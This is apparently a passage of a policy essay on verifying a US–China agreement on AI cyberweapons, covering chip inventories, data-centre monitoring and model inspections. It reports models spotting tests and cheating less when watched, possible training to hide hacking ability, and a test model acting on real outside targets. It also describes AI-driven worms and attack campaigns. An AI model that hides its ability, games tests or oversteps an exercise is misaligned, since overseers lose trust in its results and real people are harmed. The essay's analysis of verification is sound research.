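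A Chinese official would have reason to be suspicious. Anthropic wrote that it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the US government, and that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. The official would have only the company's word that its partners were fixing software and that nobody was telling American intelligence about the flaws. An American official would have the same doubts about a Chinese programme.

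Anthropic acknowledged in June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. Part of its response has been to vet users. In October it introduced three tiers of access, with fewer blocks on what the models will do, for security professionals who qualify. A government cannot vet the members of a rival's army the way a company vets its customers.

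### Existing norms and the missing treaty

The rules governments have accepted so far mostly concern conduct. ICT4Peace's *Global Cyber Security and permanent Mechanism* (2026) recounts how UN expert groups agreed on reports in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. The 2015 report listed eleven voluntary norms. Among other things, a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure in violation of international law, attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents, or knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts. States should also encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. None of the norms limits the cyberweapons a state may build, and no inspector checks whether states follow them.

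The talks now take place in the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on the security of information technology. A UN working group agreed by consensus to create it in July 2025, as *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explains. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the forum's first full session in July 2026, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The forum's thematic groups are due to meet on 7–11 December 2026, according to the schedule of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

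Another study, UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), published in September, examines these cyber talks for lessons that could help discussions of military AI, including on accountability and confidence building. Some of the 2015 norms would carry over easily. The norm on critical infrastructure needs little rewriting, because disabling a hospital's computers does the same harm whether a person or a model does it. But none of the norms requires a human to authorise an attack, so diplomats would have to write a new one.

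In 2015 the United States and China made a narrower promise not to steal trade secrets through cyberspace for the benefit of their companies. Whether a theft breaks that promise depends on its purpose, and a victim that discovers its designs were copied may never learn whether they went to a company or stayed with an intelligence agency. The Wilson Center's *Arms Control in Cyberspace* suggested that the two governments' broader commitment to promote norms could lead to a ban on attacking each other's critical infrastructure, but no such ban followed.

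*Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) gives four reasons for the lack of a treaty, and AI has affected some more than others. The first is that states cannot measure each other's strength. Attack code cannot be counted like warheads, because it can be copied endlessly and often works only against a particular target. Borghard and Lonergan thought skill was easier to assess but hard to limit. AI weakens this objection somewhat, because some of that skill is now in models that testers can score, and the chips used to train those models can be counted.

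Their second reason is that nobody can predict the military effects of such fast-changing technology, so an agreement might be out of date as soon as it was signed. AI has made this worse, as the sudden jump in results on the Zero Energy network suggests.

Monitoring is the third obstacle. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and no government would allow that. Spying from outside is risky because, unlike a satellite taking photographs, a spy has to enter the network to check compliance, which looks like preparing an attack. The difficulty of monitoring remains a serious objection to limits on attack code, but less so to limits on large training runs, which leave traces outside the network. The fourth obstacle is enforcement, which includes the problem of proving who was responsible.

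These technical explanations leave out part of the politics. Vaynman and Volpe note that after American and Russian officials discussed a ban in 1996, Russia repeatedly proposed cyber disarmament treaties at the UN and the United States consistently opposed them. They count the absence of a cyber treaty as strong support for their theory, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a government that expected to win the contest might have refused even a perfectly verifiable treaty.

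### Five things an agreement could restrict

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do rather than what they have. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which an enemy would notice, while leaving states free to make them. But nobody can respond to a breach of such a ban until after the damage is done. The table begins with restrictions on use and ends with one that applies before a weapon exists.

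| What the agreement restricts | What an outsider could observe | When | How a state could comply in form only | Legitimate work affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on named targets, such as hospitals or nuclear command | Disrupted services, and sometimes traces of a break-in | Usually during or after the harm | Disable a supplier the target depends on, or break in and wait | Very little |
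| Release of self-spreading systems | Copies on victims' machines, often in several countries | After release, perhaps before most of the harm | Attack thousands of machines from a central server instead | Little, if researchers keep test worms on isolated networks |
| Operation without human authorisation | The attack, but not who approved it | After the harm, if ever | Have an officer approve a whole campaign at once | Automated defences and security testing |
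| Possession of models above a tested cyber capability | Test results for public models, and nothing for secret ones | Before the harm, but only with the owner's cooperation | Make the model underperform, or keep its attack tools separate | Project Glasswing and most advanced programming models |
| Training runs above a compute threshold | Large data centres, power use and chip purchases | Before or during training | Split a run into smaller ones, or train more efficiently | All large-scale AI training, though a duty to declare need not stop it |

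Under a ban on attacking named targets, victims do much of the monitoring, since hospital staff, for example, know when their systems have stopped working. The political scientist Joseph Nye, quoted in Zabierek, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), thought states might agree to spare certain civilian targets even if traditional treaties were unworkable in cyberspace. A ban covering nuclear command systems is harder to monitor. An intruder there could be dangerous without disrupting anything, so the clause should forbid entry as well as damage. Even then, the victim may not want to admit that anyone got in.

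Accidents are another problem for such a ban. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recall that Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. An AI system could similarly stray into a hospital's network.

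A breach of a ban on releasing self-spreading systems is easier to observe, because the weapon leaves copies of itself on other people's machines. An AI worm's copies may use different methods, but a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built has to put a language model on some of the machines it captures, and such a large file is hard to hide. The evidence may still come too late to prevent the first damage.

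Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres was technically allowed, as Lamberth and Scharre observe. A cyberweapons clause that mentioned only "worms" could be evaded in the same way. It would be better to prohibit any system that takes control of machines without their owners' permission and uses them to take control of others. Lamberth and Scharre also find that in wartime, states have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. This is a reason to forbid every release of such a system, including those aimed at military networks.

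A requirement for human authorisation would be the hardest of the five to check. A victim may be able to tell from the speed of an attack that software chose the individual steps, but not whether an officer approved the attack first. Anthropic could describe the approvals in the GTG-1002 campaign because the attackers were using its model. A state using its own model would leave no such record with an outside company. The rule could also hamper defenders, who may need software to cut off an intruder in seconds.

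Limits on possession face the Glasswing problem. A treaty could avoid it by banning weapons according to their purpose, as the ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind people does. Lamberth and Scharre consider that ban a success. But the maker of a general-purpose model can truthfully say that it designed the model for programming. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had to separate general machinery from machinery meant for weapons, but many machines served both purposes. Vaynman and Volpe report that Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work. A limit based on a model's tested skill avoids arguments about purpose, but it would have stopped Mythos Preview from finding flaws for its partners to repair.

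A compute threshold also avoids the question of purpose. If a rule covers every training run above a certain size, inspectors do not have to tell a medical model from a cyberweapon. They have to establish only that a large run took place and that the state declared it. Vaynman and Volpe class high-performance computers as both indistinguishable and highly integrated, which seems to put training runs in the dead zone too, but a threshold removes the need to distinguish between uses. Secrets remain at risk, because the same data centre may serve companies and spies. This is closer to the position of warships and aircraft, which states have managed to limit by relying on their own intelligence or restricting what inspectors could see.

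Daley defends the threshold as a practical warning sign for now. A large training run needs chips, power and coordination, which can produce evidence before the model is finished. He also describes how the threshold could fail. A state could divide the work among several companies or countries, or better methods could produce a dangerous model from a smaller run. Some models also become more capable when they use more computing power to answer a question, without new training. A small attack system built from a model that anyone can download would fall far below the threshold.

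### Which promise could be checked

The first promise in the running case, on systems that attack and spread without human authorisation, combines several of these restrictions. Outsiders are unlikely to see a state build such a system, but they could see a release once copies began to turn up. The state that released it could then use the words "without human authorisation" as an excuse by saying that a general approved the operation, and outsiders could not disprove this.

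The designers could make this promise easier to check by dropping those words from the clause on release. Each state would then promise not to release any system that spreads through other people's networks, whoever had approved it. Both governments would lose the option of launching a worm under human orders, but they have good reasons to avoid weapons they cannot recall. They could keep the rule on human authorisation as a separate promise for attacks that do not spread, as long as neither relied on verifying it. They could also keep the ban on building, mainly as a basis for complaint if a defector or a leaked document exposed a secret programme.

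The second promise, to declare every training run above the threshold, is the only one that either side could check before any harm was done. A state that accused another of hiding a run would not have to prove that the model was a weapon. But a state could declare a run honestly, then secretly adapt the finished model for attack with far less computing than the run required. The other side would learn from the declaration that a powerful new model was coming and would have time to strengthen its networks, but it would not learn what the model was for.

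A threshold fixed in the text of the agreement would become less useful as training methods improved. The two states could instead put it in an annex and review it at least once a year. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous training runs, but it would also bring more data centres under scrutiny, and both governments would have to decide how many they were willing to open.

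## Checking chips and data centres

In the running case, the United States and China would each need to check the other's declaration of its large training runs. To do that, each would need to know roughly how many AI chips the other has, where they are and what they have been used for. Neither would let the other copy its models. Researchers have worked out a procedure that begins with an inventory of chips and ends with a search for any left out of it. Governments could carry out parts of it now, but other parts depend on equipment that nobody has built.

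### Declaring the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends an inventory of chips rather than of data centres. A government might hide a data centre, and better ways of splitting up training let several small sites replace a large one. Advanced chips are harder to obtain unnoticed, because only a few companies can make them.

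In the simplest version, each state reports how many chips it has and where they are. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install security cameras to check that nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

The two states would also have to agree on which chips to list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would allow no unmonitored group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That treaty is much stricter than the running case, since it would ban all training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. An agreement that only required states to declare their largest runs could leave larger groups of chips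 unmonitored, but it would still have to cover some modest sites, since Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together.

Chips could also report their own locations. A trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must have come from less than about 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, the method relies on a secret key inside each chip, and a government that has existing chips in its own laboratory may be able to extract the key.

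### Checking the count

Inspectors can count only the chips that their hosts show them, so they need an independent estimate of how many there should be. Nuclear inspectors solve the same problem for uranium and plutonium with bookkeeping. For chips, the number a country has made and imported, minus the number it has exported or scrapped, should match the number it declares.

Chips are easier to track than most goods. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips close to the most advanced, and three companies, TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States, dominated production of the most advanced ones. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they were to use as of April 2026, and considers a registry of chips achievable in the near term. Analysts can already use customs records to spot chips travelling through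 unexpected countries.

Chip records would be less reliable for China than for the United States. Customs records do not show the real destination of smuggled chips, and China is investing heavily in making its own advanced chips, which need not cross a border. Chips sold before the agreement would be a problem in both countries. Scher and colleagues would not rely on states to submit their existing chips voluntarily, because each government would assume that the other was hiding some. They also reject monitoring only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

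Even a small error in the count could matter. If a country declares a million chips, a 1 percent error in the other side's estimate amounts to 10,000 chips. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second in a number format that developers often use for training. Running at 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 A100s would complete 10^25 operations in about three months, and newer chips would take less time. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

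Electricity use and satellite images provide a rougher check. A large data centre needs a grid connection and cooling equipment, and it gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. But Ansari notes that inspectors cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. Smaller training runs may not stand out at all. BLOOM, a large open language model released in 2022, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts during training.

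### Six layers of evidence

Once the two governments roughly agree on the number of chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what its owner says it is, and rule out undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. The paper considers only work that uses thousands of chips for months, and describes six sources of evidence, or layers, that could help with both tasks.

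| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | A rival may have designed or built the chip | Some features exist; new ones need 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables between chips compare the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chip | Several months to two years for early versions |
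| Physical sensors | Meters measure power or other signals, and trusted computers check whether the declared work explains them | Different work can produce similar readings | Basic meters now; reliable analysis needs more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Those who know may be few and loyal | Now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Now |
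| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies, intercepts and hacking | The results are hard to show to anyone else | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues' summary of the layers gives no building times. Ansari provides the times for chips, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, provides the shorter estimate for network devices. The two-year figure is Scher and Thiergart's estimate for designing and testing a secure processor that inspectors could attach to existing chips. None of these estimates includes time for negotiating access.

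Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify an agreement on its own, and that combining them would give much more confidence. If three layers each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a large hidden run, and failed independently, at least one would expose it 87.5 percent of the time. But the layers may not fail independently. A flaw in one manufacturer's chips could undermine both the chips' own records and any sensor analysis that relied on those chips.

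The three layers that depend on people can reveal what a model is for, which matters for cyberweapons. A power meter can show that a data centre was busy, but an engineer may know that the model was for breaking into electricity companies. Governments could also use these layers soonest. They may not work equally well in both countries, because potential whistleblowers will consider how their own government treats people who talk to foreign inspectors.

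### Sealed chips and a shared data centre

Some leading AI chips already have a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor where a program can run without the machine's owner reading or changing it. Cloud companies offer this to customers who do not want to trust them with private data. The chip can also issue a signed statement of which program it is running, using a key that the manufacturer built in. In principle, a laboratory could use such statements to prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model.

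Ansari says this use still needs research. As of April 2026, the sealed mode on Nvidia's chips did not support work spread over many chips, and large training runs use hundreds or thousands. Researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's SGX, an older version of the technology. In the running case, Chinese officials would also have to accept signatures from chips designed by an American company.

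No chip can resist a government with a specialised laboratory and unlimited time. Ansari argues that chips do not need to, because attacking thousands of them individually would be impractical. A realistic standard is that tampering should leave evidence, as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors use. The greater danger is a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

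Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that could use either the sealed mode of existing chips or new hardware on the network. Both versions rely on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters computed from files. Someone who has only the string cannot work out the contents of the file, but anyone who later receives the file can repeat the calculation to confirm that it has not changed.

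While a data centre runs, the verified hardware produces commitments to the code, the training data and the model, and sends them to the other state. That state later chooses some of them to investigate. The owner then sends the corresponding files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the two states have built and guard together. Computers there check that the files match the commitments and test whether the work followed the rules. The inspecting state can keep some of its tests secret so that the owner cannot prepare for them. Only the results leave the building.

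Harack and colleagues believe that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion assuming that developers can spread training over many sites at little cost and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They prefer verification devices outside the chip, because states could make these with older manufacturing methods that both sides can inspect, whereas nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

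Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the same equipment. They call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order", and they expect most technical methods to need years of research. They hope generous physical access can make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could confirm, without reading any code, that a data centre's chips are in groups of 128 with only slow connections between groups. This arrangement works for answering users' questions, which takes little communication between groups, but it is inefficient for a large training run.

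The speed limit may not work as a substitute for long. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) using computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, but as training comes to tolerate slower connections, a speed limit becomes weaker evidence that chips are not being used for it.

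Physical inspection is the only verification method in Ansari's review that is rated ready for use now. The methods a treaty would need most, such as reliable meters inside chips, are among the least developed. Chip production may become less concentrated while engineers work on these meters, which would make it harder to require every manufacturer to install them. The arrangements Washington and Beijing made in 2026 include neither a shared data centre nor joint work on verification equipment, so the five years have not started.

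### Repeating a sample of the work

The shared data centre would mainly repeat small parts of the declared work. In training, a model's parameters change slightly with each batch of data, and the developer saves a snapshot of them at regular intervals. A checker can start from one snapshot, process the same data in the same order and see whether the result matches the next snapshot. If it does, that stretch of training probably happened as declared.

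The checker repeats randomly chosen stretches of the run, because repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) shows how few checks are enough. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks will find one with 96 percent probability. When 1 percent are false, about 320 checks will do. The number of checks does not grow with the size of the data centre, although 0.1 percent of a larger data centre's work is a larger amount of computing.

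Verified work can then help inspectors rule out hidden work. For example, a site with 10,000 A100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of them, 360,000 are unaccounted for. At the speed assumed earlier, those hours could supply about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, so reaching 10^25 would take more than five years of monthly gaps of that size.

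The method has some practical difficulties. Because computers round their results, chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers, so a checker has to tolerate small mismatches. Software that gives identical results every time would help, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published tools for this in April 2026. Sampling also tests only recorded work, so inspectors need taps or sensors to show that the records are complete. Ansari places this kind of proof in the research category, meaning it is plausible but lacks a working prototype.

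### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Zero-knowledge proofs might one day reduce the need for a shared building. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, an employer could learn that a worker is fit to work at heights without seeing any medical records. Similarly, a laboratory might prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10^25 operations without disclosing the model or the data.

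Cryptographers have built zero-knowledge proofs for some AI calculations, including training. But Ansari cites earlier work by Yonadav Shavit, who concluded that producing the proofs was too inefficient for large training runs and proposed a jointly trusted cluster of computers instead.

Some checks depend on information from outside the calculation, such as an expert's judgment or a laboratory experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026) proves that no method can make every check of this kind zero-knowledge, even if both sides are allowed far more computing time than the check itself takes. To avoid being fooled, the checker may have to consult the outside source directly, and the question can reveal the secret. For instance, a company that wants to verify a rival's claims about a new drug cannot order a test of the molecule without learning what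 the molecule is.

Counting operations is an ordinary calculation, so this limit does not prevent a zero-knowledge proof that a run stayed under a threshold. It could affect a rule about how dangerous a model is, because checking the rule may depend on answers from a test network or an expert reviewer. Chiesa and colleagues showed that the limit can be avoided if the outside source digitally signs each answer. Two governments could use this method if both trusted the testing laboratory that signed, but the laboratory would still see whatever it tested.

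### What the 2026 experiments found

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether a sensor outside a chip can reveal what the chip is doing. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity while the chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The chip's declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of that work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar.

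The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors, which unlike this one had learned from examples of training, reached 97 or 98 percent accuracy in ordinary conditions, but one of them caught only 43 percent of the training when the disguise was unfamiliar.

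These numbers are impressive, but they come from one chip with one small model. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, and a commercial data centre does far more than three kinds of declared work. The disguises were also fixed in advance, whereas a government would study the detector and adapt. Kimpson found the more basic weakness that the detector can miss hidden training if the original recordings are incomplete or contaminated. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely and periodically test the detector with training they had arranged themselves.

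An alarm in this system means only that the chip did something its owner had not declared. Ordinary scientific computing set it off almost continuously, so inspectors would need to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions rather than proof of a violation.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ran a different experiment, described in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, to find out how much computing a power meter can rule out. The total energy a chip uses is its number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, plus an overhead for things such as idling. A meter measures only the total. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the type of arithmetic and the data. The same reading could therefore mean that the chip did a few operations that each used a lot of energy, or many that each used little.

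The result is the largest amount of hidden work that the meter could not exclude, divided by the amount of declared-type work the chip could do at full capacity. Even when the inspector could also confirm the type of arithmetic in the declared work, the result was at least 0.41, demonstrated in real runs, and at most 1.16, calculated as a worst case. A meter might therefore miss hidden work equal to the chip's entire capacity for declared-type work. The figure fell to 0.059 only if the inspector could repeat the declared work, knew the chip's operating speed and could make further assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead. There is not yet a deployable method for checking the chip's speed.

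The two experiments are compatible because the first used rapid changes in the current, sampled about 200,000 times a second, to recognise a kind of work, while the second used total energy to estimate the amount of computing. The second result is more discouraging for a treaty that limits that amount, and it suggests that power meters should support other evidence rather than replace it.

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead. Their device would compute a fingerprint, a form of commitment, of everything that enters or leaves. An inspector could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it against the declared work. A state that ran undeclared work would then have trouble getting the results out of the building.

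The design's most original feature is that neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Passive optical splitters copy the light in each cable, so both sides can watch the traffic without altering it. When the device needs random numbers, each side carries out half of the process that generates them, so neither can choose the outcome. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

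They have not built one. A software simulation of part of the design handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. The scheme also assumes that no other connection leaves the building, which guards and inspectors would have to ensure. Some information could still escape within the AI's ordinary answers. For a very large data centre running at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues put this leak at up to 40 million bits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model out of the building in less than three days. Software that always gives the same answer to the same input could reduce the leak considerably.

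### Looking for undeclared sites

This equipment helps only at sites that inspectors know about. To find the others, governments would go back to the chip records and look for chips that a factory shipped but nobody declared. Investigators can use such gaps to work out which company or shipping route to examine. Satellite images, electricity records and construction permits can then narrow the search. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to the six layers because these sources are less robust.

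People may provide better leads. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI research. An intelligence agency could notice if dozens of them left their usual jobs or stopped publishing, although there might be an innocent explanation. A secret project also needs builders, electricians and suppliers, any of whom could reveal it.

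States can use these signs to choose sites to visit, but none of the signs proves that a hidden data centre exists. The agreement would therefore need a right of challenge inspection, which lets a state demand access at short notice to a site it suspects, even one that its rival never declared. Such visits raise the hardest questions about secrecy, particularly at military bases. The search also has to be quick enough for the state to respond before the hidden project gives its rival an advantage.

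### Why a chip count is a weak guide to cyberweapons

If every part of this procedure worked, the two governments would know how much computing each had done and often whether it was training, but not its purpose. Harack and colleagues are hopeful about verifying many other AI agreements, but they think robust agreements on creating cyberweapons are infeasible because states can develop and stockpile the weapons in secret.

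Fine-tuning a finished model for attack typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it, according to Ansari. For a model whose declared training run used 10^25 operations, that would be fewer than 10^23.

A state may not need to train a large model to build such a weapon, since the worm that Guan and colleagues tested needed only an open-weight model and a single high-end chip. Inspectors could account for every large data centre in China and the United States without learning anything about a system that small.

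Better algorithms could also quickly make the threshold outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need about 3.7 × 10^23 in three years, or one twenty-seventh as much. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may by itself have been worth about two years of such progress.

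Some capable models already fall below the thresholds governments have chosen. Scher and colleagues estimate that two models near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. Both figures are no more than half of the European Union's threshold of 10^25. An American executive order of 2023, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26, at least twenty times what either model used.

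Outsiders cannot confidently estimate how much computing went into many AI models, even ones on sale, because too little information is public. A foreign government is unlikely to do much better with a secret laboratory unless it has spies inside. Limits on compute would still have some effect, because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But they would do more to slow the development of the strongest general models than to stop a state from turning an existing model into a weapon.

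In the running case, the annual review of the threshold would therefore have to consider what recent models can do as well as how much computing they used. The two states could also require tests of hacking ability for every model above the threshold, perhaps in the shared data centre. The tests would give each state some warning of how dangerous the other's declared models were. For a small system built from a downloaded model, warning would most likely come from someone who had worked on it or from a network it had already attacked.

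## Inspecting laboratories and military units without exposing their secrets

Chip records cannot show what a model is for. Inspectors on site could ask the staff who built it, read code and logs, and run tests that may show what it can do. They would also see things the agreement does not cover, which at a military cyber unit may include its most valuable secrets.

### Testing what a model can do

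Chinese inspectors who want to know how dangerous a declared American model is could give it ordinary hacking tools, place it in an isolated imitation of a company network and see how far it gets, much as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Zero Energy. If the model takes over the network, the inspectors know it is dangerous, because it can do at least that much with those tools. If it fails, they can't conclude that it is safe, because the owner may have trained it to do badly, or the inspectors may not have found the instructions that bring out its best work.

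A high score would be a warning to the other side to strengthen its networks. It would not breach the agreement in the running case, which sets no limit on a model's skill.

Even a sound test result applies only to the copy tested. The state could hand over a weaker model and keep the real one. If it had made a cryptographic commitment to the model when a declared training run finished, inspectors could check that the model they received was the one committed to, but they would not learn about a second model trained in secret or changes made after they left. Fine-tuning takes so little computing that a state could pass the test and have an attack version soon afterwards.

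A model may also detect that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

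A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to an inspector only if it changes what the model does, and there is less evidence on that. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal states. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, a judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

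*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), also posted on LessWrong, measured one such change. In an environment that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when a line at the top of the instructions said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

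These findings cast more doubt on tests of a model's behavior than on tests of its ability. An inspector who checks whether a model refuses to spread through a network needs it to behave as it would outside the test, and Fable 5.2 evidently did not. None of the experiments shows a model hiding its hacking ability on its own initiative, but a government could train a model to hide it whenever it detected signs of a test. A model that detects tests easily would be well suited to such training.

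Tests can also do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model's cyber safeguards were off and it had internet access, which was then standard in the institute's cyber tests but no longer is. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. If an American model did this during a Chinese inspection, the inspection might look like an attack. A joint test site would need to have no outside connections, and the two governments would have to agree beforehand who would be responsible if something escaped.

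### Code, logs and staff

Inspectors can read the ordinary software around a model, such as the framework that divided attacks into small tasks in the GTG-1002 campaign. With full logs from that campaign, an inspector could have seen when the operators gave their approval and how much the model did between approvals. Inspectors cannot determine a model's purpose from its parameters, which even its developers struggle to interpret.

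*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposed a way to inspect such software without opening all of it. The proposal concerns machines such as military drones, which contain many separate subsystems. Some subsystems would be "quarantine zones", which stay secret and which inspectors assume are under AI control. Others would be "verification zones", where inspectors can read the code and trace where its instructions come from. If inspectors can confirm that the part of a drone that fires its weapon takes orders only from a human operator, they do not need to see the rest. They would also record a hash of the approved code so that they could detect changes on a later visit.

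Code inspection suits a drone because every shot has to pass through a physical firing mechanism. A cyberweapon has no such part, so its owner can copy the software, delete the approval step and run the copy elsewhere while the original continues to pass inspection. Logs have the same weakness, since a state can keep accurate logs at the site it shows inspectors and do the forbidden work at another. Code inspection could help a state show that the systems it openly operates wait for human approval, but it would do little to expose a system the state was hiding.

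Staff may know about a system hidden from inspectors and could reveal it. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear programme from UN inspectors for years. Coe and Vaynman note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the hidden work was discovered only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

An agreement can make it safer for staff at laboratories and military units to talk to inspectors. At present, an American engineer who told a Chinese inspector about a classified programme would be committing a serious crime, and a Chinese engineer who spoke to an American inspector would face at least as much danger. Each state would have to change its law so that staff could report breaches of the agreement, and nothing else, to a named body without fear of prosecution. Interviews would have to take place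 without a government official in the room, and some witnesses would need a way to leave the country with their families.

Each government would suspect, with reason, that the other would use these interviews to recruit spies. Inspectors could protect informants a little by choosing interviewees at random, so that being interviewed would not identify anyone as an informant. Random selection would not stop an intelligence officer on the inspection team from trying to recruit the people interviewed.

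### Enough access to catch cheating, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman think this kind of suspicion explains why arms control is so rare. Two rivals that both limit their weapons can keep the same balance of power for less money, so they ought to agree more often than they do. But access that reveals cheating may also reveal how to fight the state that grants it.

In their mathematical model, one state could arm in secret while the other watches. In each period the first state can pay a cost k to try to build a new weapon, and it succeeds with probability λ. The other detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, which rises as inspectors get more access. Let G be what the weapon would be worth to the cheater, compared with its position if the deal collapsed. Let S be what the two states together save by having a deal, which is also the most that the watching state can afford to offer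 for compliance. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the would-be cheater can be trusted only if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The bracket on the left is the chance that the cheating becomes known, either because the weapon works and the cheater reveals it or because inspectors find the attempt first. Multiplying it by S gives the reward the cheater can expect to lose. The right side is the expected gain from the weapon, minus the cost of trying.

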